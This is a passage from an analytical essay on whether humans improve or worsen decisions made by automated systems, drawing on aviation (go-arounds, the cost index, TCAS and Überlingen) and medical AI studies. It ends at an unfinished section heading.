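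Going around can also be dangerous. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If a machine enforced the policy on all 4,000 unstable approaches, the number of potentially hazardous go-arounds would rise from about 12 to about 400. Most of these would hurt nobody, and crews might get better at a manoeuvre they now rarely fly. Even so, enforcing the policy every time could make flying more dangerous if its criteria class too many harmless approaches as unstable.

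Blajev and Curtis acknowledge this. They say a crew should go around only when continuing is riskier, and that the existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches that carry very little risk. Pilots told them that the criteria were unrealistic. Their report proposes new criteria for airlines to try, and NASA has also worked on alternatives in *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*. Blajev and Curtis also recommend automatic alerts for unstable approaches and landings, which they think could be the most effective single improvement. So there is a good case for a machine that advises the crew, but a weaker one for a machine that decides while experts are still revising what it should aim for.

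### Diverting for a sick passenger

*In-Flight Medical Events on Commercial Airline Flights* (Alves, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers 77,790 cases on 84 airlines in 2022 and 2023 in which a passenger fell ill and the crew consulted a doctor on the ground. This happened on about one flight in 212, and the aircraft diverted in 1.7 per cent of cases.

Nearly everyone would accept a diversion for an obvious heart attack, but they may disagree about one for chest pain that could be indigestion. The sick passenger may want the nearest hospital or may be desperate to get home. Two hundred other people want to arrive on time, and an unplanned landing at a less familiar airport may add a little risk for all of them.

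The airline pays for a diversion, and even that cost is uncertain. MedAire, a company that sells medical advice to airlines, puts it at between $15,000 and $200,000, while *Approaches to Medical Emergencies on Commercial Flights* gives an upper figure of $893,000. *Data-driven estimation of the impact of diversions due to in-flight medical emergencies* (Lewis, Gawron and colleagues, 2021) found that medical diversions seemed to cause less disruption than others, but it lacked cost data for some flights.

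In the study by Alves and colleagues, the odds of diversion were about 20 times as high with a suspected stroke and about 8 times as high with an acute cardiac emergency. They were also nearly 8 times as high when a doctor on board volunteered to help, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Doctors may give more weight to the patient and less to the schedule, or crews may ask for a doctor when a passenger looks very ill in ways that the records don't capture.

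An older study described by the Flight Safety Foundation makes the second explanation plausible. It covered 4,068 medical events at a Hong Kong airline whose policy was to call for volunteers only if the ground doctors recommended it or the passenger was obviously critically ill. Flights diverted in 2.7 per cent of the cases with a volunteer and 0.3 per cent of the others.

Alves and colleagues recorded diversions, transfers to hospital and deaths in flight. None of these measures shows whether landing early helped the passenger because, as with bail, nobody sees what would have happened after the other choice. A rule trained on such records would reproduce crews' and doctors' decisions about when to divert, much as Goldberg's equations reproduced his psychologists' judgements. It might apply their policy more consistently than they do, but the records couldn't show whether the policy was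 right.

### The cost index

Flying faster saves time and burns more fuel. Airlines tell the flight management computer how to make this trade with a setting called the cost index, which is the cost of a minute of flying divided by the cost of a kilogram of fuel. (Some manufacturers use other units.) Airbus' *getting to grips with the cost index* (1998) derives it from the cost of a trip:

trip cost = fuel price × fuel + cost per minute × minutes + fixed costs

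The fixed costs are the same at any speed, so they don't affect the choice. Dividing the rest by the fuel price leaves the quantity that the computer has to minimise:

fuel + cost index × minutes

Suppose a minute costs $20 and a kilogram of fuel costs 80 cents. The index is then 25, so it is worth burning up to 25 extra kilograms to save a minute. A flight that takes 100 minutes and burns 4,000 kilograms scores 4,000 + 2,500 = 6,500. A faster flight that takes 97 minutes and burns 4,100 kilograms scores 6,525, so the slower flight is cheaper by $20. At an index of 40, the scores become 8,000 and 7,980, so the faster flight is cheaper.

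An index of zero means only fuel matters, and the highest setting means only time does. On a typical flight, a Boeing 757 cruises at 77.8 per cent of the speed of sound at zero and 84.7 per cent at the highest setting (Roberson, 2007, *Fuel Conservation Strategies*).

The formula has no term for safety. Airbus calls safety the prime factor in any airline operation, and designers account for it by limiting what the computer can choose. On the Boeing 737, for example, the computer's own descent speed targets cannot exceed 330 knots, 10 knots below the maximum.

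Limits make the trade-off between money and safety harder to see, but airlines still have to make it. Carrying more fuel than the required reserve gives a crew more time if the weather worsens, but the added weight makes the aircraft burn more fuel. Suppose an extra tonne costs $30 a flight and prevents one fatal crash in 100 million flights. The airline would pay $3 billion for each crash prevented. An airline that doesn't carry the extra tonne is in effect deciding that this is too much, even if nobody there has done the calculation. Its passengers might decide differently, and the airline could not realistically make enough flights to find out who was right.

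### Clear outcomes also produce good experts

Kahneman, who wants algorithms to replace people whenever possible, spent several years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying how fire commanders make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably predict what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

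Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The infants showed signs that predicted infection, and the nurses had seen many sick infants. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but public information contains almost nothing that predicts a share's price.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. Crews who land from unstable approaches have a milder version of this problem, because nearly every such landing ends well and seems to confirm that continuing was safe.

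Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs. Its builders must be confident that they have the right variables, and must have a reliable, measurable outcome and a body of similar cases. Conditions must be unlikely to change soon, and the benefit must justify the cost. Apart from the cost, a human expert needs much the same things. This weakens the argument for replacing people when the outcome is clear, because the regularity and feedback that make a rule easy to build also help people become good experts.

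This affects how far the evidence for the first premise extends to flying. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experience produced real skill. Clinical psychologists, college admissions officers and court judges were among those who performed poorly, and test pilots were among the real experts. The rule's victories over psychologists and admissions committees came from the kind of work in which people learn least from experience. (A test pilot's job is of course different from an airline pilot's.)

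Skill is also uneven within a single profession, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. A pilot gets immediate feedback on every touchdown but almost none on whether a diversion was necessary. Years of experience are therefore good evidence that a pilot can land well, but poor evidence that they can judge when to divert.

Machines can still outperform people where both have learned well. Chess masters meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and computers overtook them long ago. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do much better than people when cues are so weak that people miss them or use them inconsistently, and when the environment is so predictable that people could get nearly everything right but occasionally stop paying attention. Their example of the second case is the automatic transport systems in airports, and holding an airliner at a fixed height for eight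 hours seems to be another. An airline's case for automating such work depends much more on how often pilots' attention lapses than on how clear the goal is.

### Medicine, where the goals compete

A doctor whose airliner had landed itself in near-zero visibility wondered when machines would take over the hardest diagnoses in the same way. Lazarus (2026), in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, replies that an automatic landing has a fixed runway and a narrow purpose, whereas in medicine "the destination itself may be contested".

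Doctors can offer an 85-year-old woman with cancer a treatment that would probably give her four more months and make her sick for two of them. Even if a model forecast both numbers perfectly, the better choice would depend on what she wants. She might want every available day, or want to feel well at a wedding in June, and her children might disagree with her.

Medicine also relies on substitute measures. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians* replies to a commentary by Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla, who argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, even those who use AI. Ranji objects that much of their evidence concerns steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and that decades of work on hospital quality have shown that better scores on such steps don't always mean better care. In a trial at Kenyan clinics,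 for instance, AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

Lazarus is right about the hardest medical decisions, but he compares them with one of the clearest decisions in aviation. Some medical questions are clear too, such as the diagnosis of throat infections, which Kahneman and Klein mention as a task on which algorithms did much better than clinicians. And a captain with a sick passenger has to weigh all the competing goals of a medical decision, as well as the needs of the two hundred other people on board.

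### Settling the trade-offs in advance

Competing goals don't rule out automation, because whoever makes the decision has to weigh them somehow. A captain who continues to the destination has implicitly judged how much delay matters, and another captain might judge it differently the next day. If people debate the weights once, in public, and then write them into a rule, similar cases get similar treatment and critics can see what they object to. Kahneman and Klein say that algorithms have largely replaced loan officers in deciding on personal loans, and have made those decisions fairer, faster and cheaper.

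Aviation already settles some trade-offs in advance. Engineers set the penalties in ACAS X long before any two aircraft meet, when they have time to test the consequences. No crew could weigh needless warnings against collision risk in the seconds available. For decisions like that, it is clearly better to set the weights beforehand.

The cost index is a less encouraging example. It concerns only money and time, one company sets it, and the computer applies it consistently. Yet Airbus described a dozen different airline practices and thought some might reflect difficulties with the concept. One airline changed the index with the price of fuel but ignored the cost of time, and another adapted its values from other aircraft models. Roberson, a senior safety pilot at Boeing, describes an airline that used indices of 30 and 45 on two types of 737 when the best value for both was 12. Correcting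 the indices across its fleets would have saved $4 million to $5 million a year and added one to three minutes to a typical trip. Jeppesen's *Flight Deck in Focus* (August 2026) claimed that most operators still use one fixed number for a whole fleet, though Jeppesen sells software to replace fixed indices.

A rule with the wrong weights repeats the same mistake on every flight, which makes the mistake easier to find than the scattered errors of individual pilots, if someone checks. A study at Roberson's airline could find the best index because fuel and time both have prices. A patient's comfort has no such price, so a similar study could not find the correct weight for it.

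A rule could instead include each patient's stated priorities as an input. That would deal with differences between patients, but some people discover what they want only by talking it through, and they may change their minds as an illness progresses. Recht adds that doctors and judges with discretion often consider benefits that the official score leaves out. Rule-makers can add these benefits to the score only once they know about them, and they often learn about them from the people whose discretion they are removing.

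The second premise therefore holds for a decision when the people affected have accepted a way of scoring the results, including the weight given to each result, and when the score matches what they care about closely enough. Collision avoidance comes close to this standard. Decisions about unstable approaches could meet it with better criteria. To meet it for medical diversions, an airline would have to state how many missed connections it would accept to give a sick passenger a slightly better chance of surviving, and defend that number to its passengers.

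## Whether a person who can override the machine improves the result

In Meehl's example of the man with the broken leg, nobody doubts that a person who knows about the leg should overrule the model. That person has a fact the model lacks, is certain of it, and can see that it settles the question.

Airline crews sometimes have facts like that. They may smell burning before any sensor registers smoke, or see a snowplough on a runway that should be empty. Comparisons of experts with rules also suggest that extra facts matter. Collins quotes Grove and colleagues' conclusion that the experts had received more data than the rule in almost all of the few comparisons they won.

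But people also override machines on weaker grounds, such as a feeling that a case is unusual or the memory of a similar one that went badly. The third premise is that people who are free to step in will do this often enough to make the results worse.

### How accurate an override has to be

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A supervisor checks them all and corrects 120 of the mistakes, but also wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions. That adds 196 new errors to the 80 the supervisor missed, for a total of 276. The supervisor has made the result worse despite correcting most of the machine's mistakes. To improve it, the supervisor would have to wrongly change fewer than 120 of the correct decisions, or about 1.2 per cent.

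More generally, let e be the share of decisions that the machine gets wrong, f the share of those mistakes that the person fixes, and s the share of good decisions that the person spoils. Overriding reduces the number of errors only if

f × e > s × (1 − e)

which rearranges to

f / s > (1 − e) / e

The left side measures how well the person can tell the machine's mistakes from its good decisions. The right side is 49 for a machine that is correct 98 per cent of the time, so whatever prompts the person to step in must be more than 49 times as common when the machine is wrong as when it is correct. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague unease probably won't.

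The standard rises steeply as machines improve. The table assumes that the supervisor always fixes 60 per cent of the machine's mistakes.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors fixed | Share of good decisions the supervisor can spoil before the results get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2,700 | 1,620 | 22% |
| 98% | 200 | 120 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6 | 0.06% |

The first row is close to the older research on clinicians. In the median study, formulas were right 73 per cent of the time and clinicians 68 per cent, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. When a machine is wrong that often, even a fairly careless supervisor can improve the result.

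These sums treat all errors as equally bad. If each of the machine's mistakes did as much harm as twenty spoiled decisions, the break-even point for the 98 per cent machine would rise from 1.2 per cent to about 24 per cent. This matters in flying because a crew that diverts needlessly usually wastes only fuel and time, while a crew that wrongly continues may crash. Pilots who override the machine only to take the more cautious option can be wrong quite often and still make flying safer. But some decisions, such as whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, have no cautious option.

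### Why people step in too often

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is more accurate than they are. In one experiment described by Behavioral Scientist, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well MBA students would do, using data such as undergraduate scores and work experience. Participants first made practice predictions and saw the algorithm's, which were generally far better. Although they would be paid for accuracy, they generally chose not to use the algorithm. The researchers suggested that people noticed the algorithm's stupid-looking mistakes more than their own, which were more frequent.

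About three-quarters of the studies on the subject have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). (People also make the opposite mistake, and accept a machine's output without checking it.)

The aversion is understandable. In Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, Collins imagines an algorithm that is right 75 per cent of the time and a person who is right 65 per cent of the time. When they disagree, the person usually cannot tell whether the algorithm is wrong. If people could reliably recognise its mistakes, engineers could add the signs they used to the algorithm.

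Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people adjust an algorithm's forecasts by a limited amount, in some cases by only two percentage points. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. Those who made adjustments did worse than the algorithm alone, but better than people who relied entirely on their own judgement. A limited override therefore makes sense when people would otherwise refuse to use the machine. This is a weaker reason to give pilots an override, because an airline can require them to use the machine.

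Most of these participants were amateurs, but the sociologist Chris Snijders got a similar result with purchasing managers. He built a model from 5,200 purchases of computer equipment by Dutch companies and used it to predict whether other purchases would arrive on time, stay within budget and satisfy the buyer. The model's predictions were more accurate than the managers', and experienced managers did no better than new ones. Snijders found that when experts could see a model's output, their accuracy usually fell between that of unaided experts and that of the model.

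### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation on bail and may override it. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better. Sunstein, as quoted by Conversable Economist, attributes the best judges' success to information about the defendant or the circumstances that the algorithm lacks.

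If a court had to choose one policy for every judge, it would do better to abolish the override. It could instead let only the best judges keep it, if it could identify them. The business writers Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Collins quotes, recommend that companies "keep score" by comparing people's overrides with what the algorithm would have done.

Scores are reliable only when they are based on many cases. A judge whose overrides are no better than coin tosses still has a one-in-ten chance of being right in at least 30 out of 50. Researchers with records from a whole court system can allow for this luck. An airline would find it much harder to do so when ranking its captains, because a captain seldom overrules a machine on a matter of safety, and usually nobody learns what would have happened if the captain hadn't.

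### What 106 experiments found

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and human-machine teams, meaning any arrangement in which a person and a decision rule both shape the final decision. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

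When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

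This is the best general evidence for the third premise, but it has limits. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and many participants were not experts. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because it sets each team against whichever member did better in that experiment, and when two members are about equal, chance will make one of them look better. The teams lost ground mainly on tasks that involved making a decision, which is the relevant result for flying, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of text.

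### What a team needs to beat both its members

Letting a person override the machine improves the result only if the person and the machine make mistakes on different cases and the team picks the right answer often enough when they disagree.

Collins's figures of 75 and 65 per cent can show how often that is. Assume that each case has a yes-or-no answer and that the two make their mistakes independently:

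- both are right in 48.75 per cent of cases
- only the machine is right in 26.25 per cent
- only the person is right in 16.25 per cent
- both are wrong in 8.75 per cent

They disagree in 42.5 per cent of cases. If the team resolves a share c of those disagreements correctly, its accuracy is

48.75% + 42.5% × c

If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the team is right 70 per cent of the time, halfway between the accuracy of its two members and much like what Snijders found. To beat the machine, the person must choose correctly in more than 62 per cent of disagreements, the share in which the machine is right. A team that settled every disagreement correctly would be right 91.25 per cent of the time, so working with a less accurate partner can improve results a lot.

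Assuming that the person and the machine make mistakes independently is generous, because doctors and language models have learned from many of the same textbooks and may well find the same cases hard. If the person is wrong in every case where the machine is wrong, overriding can only do harm.

A person can settle disagreements with a machine well by using information it lacks, as the best bail judges seem to do. It is also easier to notice that a machine has broken down than that its decision is wrong. On the first American orbital flight, John Glenn could see his Mercury capsule drifting while its automatic controls wasted fuel on corrections. He switched to manual control to save fuel for re-entry, then went back to the automatic system, which worked, and nudged the capsule into line by eye. On the last Mercury flight the automatic system failed, and Gordon Cooper lined up the capsule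 and fired the rockets by hand. Collins, who describes these flights in Behavioral Scientist, thinks they make a strong case for letting an operator step in when a complicated new system can malfunction. But manual control also caused trouble when Scott Carpenter left both systems on together for ten minutes. He ran out of fuel during re-entry and landed 250 miles from his target.

When the answer is a number, a team can avoid having to choose between its members. A computer can combine the two estimates, giving each a fixed weight. If neither estimate is biased, the less accurate one still deserves some weight as long as

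correlation between the two errors < machine's typical error / person's typical error

Suppose a computer's forecast of the fuel left on arrival has a typical error of 100 kilograms and the captain's has one of 160. Giving the captain's estimate some weight improves the forecast if the correlation between their errors is below 0.625 (100/160). If the errors are unrelated, a weight of 28 per cent on the captain's estimate reduces the typical error to about 85 kilograms. McAfee and Brynjolfsson recommend this arrangement in the book that Collins discusses. People express their judgement as a number and a formula uses it as one more factor, so the captain contributes knowledge to the forecast but can't overrule it.

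### Chess after the engines pulled ahead

People who believe in human-machine teams used to cite freestyle chess, in which players may consult several computers during a game. A pair of American amateurs won the first tournament in 2005. Behavioral Scientist reports that successful freestyle players often had ratings no higher than a strong club player's, and overruled their computers only a few times a game. Some grandmasters did badly because they were confident enough to interfere more often.

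By 2017, according to Medical Economics, chess engines alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and engines. Engines were already far ahead of unaided people in 2014, when the world champion Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 and the best engines were rated about 3300. The usual formula for chess ratings predicts that a player that far behind would score about 8 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point.

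In chess, both players and machines see the whole position, and the rules never change, so a player has no relevant information that the engine lacks. People could improve on an engine's choice only by judging the position better, and they could no longer do that once engines surpassed them. Pilots may keep some advantage for longer, because an aircraft's computers don't receive everything that the crew can see, smell or hear over the radio. That advantage will shrink if engineers add sensors.

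### Doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone

The most important experiments for people who doubt human supervision now come from medicine. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight recent studies of doctors and language models. Only three measured all three arrangements: two by Goh and colleagues, published in 2024 and 2025, and one by McDuff and colleagues, published in 2025. The scores in the table are percentages.

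| Study | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Reasoning about a diagnosis, six written cases | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Listing the right diagnosis among ten, 302 published cases | 44.4 | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Deciding how to manage a patient, five written cases | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |

The AI alone scored highest in all three studies, although in the third it barely beat doctors with AI. Access to the AI closed about a ninth of the gap between doctors without AI and the AI alone in the first study, half in the second and about nine-tenths in the third. So the amount by which a doctor's involvement lowers the result varies, and much may depend on the task and on how doctors use the AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital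 Health & AI, points out that many participants in studies like these had never used an advanced generative AI system. It also says that the results contradict the fundamental theorem of informatics, which holds that a person with a computer will outperform either alone.

All three studies used models from 2023. Newer models do better against doctors, but the newer studies on the list don't report how doctors performed with the AI's help. In a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues, a model OpenAI released in 2024 diagnosed 76 real emergency patients from their triage notes. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two senior doctors. The model beat the better doctor by about nine patients. These results strengthen the first premise but affect the third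 only indirectly, by making it harder for a doctor's overrides to help.

Language models still make serious mistakes. In 2025, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models on 100 real cases that family doctors had sent to specialists, and the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22 per cent of cases. A doctor could do a great deal of good by catching those errors, but the test did not measure how many a doctor would catch.

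Most of these studies used written cases or actors, but Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 real patients. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, who support autonomous medical AI, say the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's, in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*.

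Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes some limits of the study. The patients mostly had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and the experienced doctors who judged the recommendations knew which had come from the AI. The AI was also not confident enough to recommend anything in 21 per cent of cases, so a clinic that used it would still need doctors for about a fifth of its patients. That would divide the work between doctors and the AI without letting doctors override the AI in the remaining cases.

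### The argument in JAMA

In August 2026 Emanuel and Baker-Butler, with Neal Khosla and his father Vinod Khosla, applied the third premise to medicine in the JAMA commentary *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which Ranji criticised for relying on steps in care. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at questioning patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better at a task, they say, a doctor who is "in (or on) the loop" to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and perhaps many, kinds of medical work by 2030.

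Besides Vaccaro's meta-analysis, there is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. Some other comparisons favour the machine. Microsoft's system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The most relevant of these studies for aviation is a 2023 trial in which a voice assistant adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. The goal was clear, results came quickly and the patients were real. Half the patients using it reached their best dose within 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Part of the gain may have come from adjusting doses more often, which a busy clinic can't easily do.

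In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel argues that if the AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. That holds if the doctor's reasons for overriding the AI stay the same as it improves. A doctor who overrode it only in something like a broken-leg case could still help, so better AI does not make every override harmful. But the evidence from judges and grandmasters suggests that most experts will override more often than that.

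Two of the four authors stand to gain if the argument succeeds. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI. Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel dismissed Vinod Khosla's forecasts as nonsense for years before changing his mind. According to the same article, Curai itself keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases.

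Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often do better than doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But patients often don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when members of the public described a case to it than when it received the written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these people were describing somebody else's illness, and that some left out important details, such as the headache being the worst of the patient's life. Their objection weakens the study as evidence about real patients.

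Wachter also compares doctors with doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but doormen also accept parcels and listen to residents' complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Doctors likewise deliver bad news and help patients decide what they want. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping doctors in charge of diagnosis would kill people, unlike keeping a doorman.

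The comparison with doormen is a good argument for keeping a person around, but not for letting that person override the machine. A doctor could explain a diagnosis and comfort the patient without having the power to change the diagnosis. Pilots' work with passengers and gate staff is likewise a reason to have someone in authority on the aircraft, but it has little bearing on whether that person should control the flight.

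The American Medical Association insists that doctors stay in the loop. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want to be treated by a language model, and says that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. These points concern what patients want and what doctors do, not whether a doctor's overrides improve a diagnosis. TecnoAndroid reports a better objection from Whyte, that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and some don't support the conclusion. The JAMA article acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found doctors equal to AI or better. In September Emanuel and Baker-Butler published a follow-up article whose title limits the forecast to "some medical tasks".

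### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation settled one version of this dispute after a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane collided at night over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Each carried TCAS, the established collision warning system. The units on two aircraft communicate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

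The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated the instruction, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller's instruction could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but he did not know that TCAS had instructed the Boeing's crew to descend. Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that he had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The Tupolev's manual described obeying air traffic control as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional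 aid, so the crew's choice was not simply disobedience.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a far larger disaster in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets converged near Tokyo's approach routes. A controller confused the two flights and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS signalled that jet's crew to climb, but they followed the controller and descended. They avoided a collision at the last moment with a manoeuvre so violent that about 100 people were injured.

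Overriding TCAS can be worse than overriding most machines because it gives two aircraft instructions that work as a pair. A doctor who wrongly changes one patient's diagnosis does not make the next patient's diagnosis wrong. When the Tupolev's crew overrode TCAS and descended, the Boeing's correct response became dangerous. The crew also had no decisive fact that TCAS lacked. TCAS measures the distance to the other aircraft about once a second, while the controller's radar picture took several seconds to update.

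In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew says the conflict is over. The exception lets pilots act on information that TCAS lacks, since it does not account for mountains and cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers its signals.

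The rule takes away the controller's override and limits the pilot's to cases close to Meehl's example, but on most airliners a pilot still has to carry out the manoeuvre. Engineers later improved the TCAS software so that it reverses its instructions more reliably when one crew does the opposite. Since 2009 Airbus has offered an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre while the pilots watch and can disconnect it.

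## How well people supervise automation

A TCAS instruction gives a pilot a specific order to obey or reject. For most of a long flight, though, the crew have nothing to respond to. They watch the autopilot hold height and course for hours, and if it disconnects they may have only seconds to take over. Someone who judges single decisions well may still be bad at monitoring and taking over, so the third premise, that human overrides make the results worse, needs a separate test here.

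### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the difficulty of supervising automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants but included some examples from cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates every task he or she can, leaving the operator with the rest, which tends to be the difficult part. The operator must now also check that the machine is working and take over when it isn't.

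Automation is hard to supervise. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and uses more data. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

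Automation takes away several things an operator needs in order to take over. Physical skills fade without use, especially timing and the sense of how hard to push, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge that people recall easily only if they use it often. The operator also needs an up-to-date mental picture of the process. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has to act at once doesn't have the time. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

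People become less prepared to supervise a machine as it improves. The first supervisors learned by doing the job themselves, but their successors may never do it, and everyone gets less practice as the machine becomes more reliable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Better automation can make flying safer even if it makes pilots worse at taking over. Suppose an autopilot unexpectedly hands over once in 1,000 hours and pilots mishandle 1 per cent of these handovers, which is one mishandled handover in 100,000 hours. If a better autopilot hands over once in 10,000 hours, but pilots are out of practice and mishandle 5 per cent, the rate falls to one in 200,000 hours. Flying would become more dangerous only if they mishandled more than 10 per cent. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect pilots to mishandle a larger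 share of handovers as automation improves, but doesn't estimate how much larger.

### More automation, worse recovery

Psychologists have studied three ways supervision fails. People can lose vigilance and stop noticing rare events. They can lose situation awareness, so that they no longer know what state the system is in or what it will do next. They can also show automation bias, accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias can make people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, or follow the machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

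In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment by how much the machine did, from gathering information to choosing an action and carrying it out. They then calculated rank correlations, which show how consistently a measure rises as automation increases, or falls if the correlation is negative.

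| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine work but made recovery from a breakdown worse. The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed information with machines that also helped choose the action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery, although the second figure seems to rest on only two experiments. A likely explanation is that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation.

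These correlations show how consistently performance fell after a failure, but not by how much, so we can't use them to work out whether pilots with a better autopilot would mishandle 5 per cent of handovers or 50. Also, most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such data can predict performance with a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather build up knowledge by observing complex work.

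Research on partly automated cars has also given mixed results. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often with the system on. The studies disagreed about whether drivers' mental workload differed between partly automated and manual driving.

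### Which skills pilots lose

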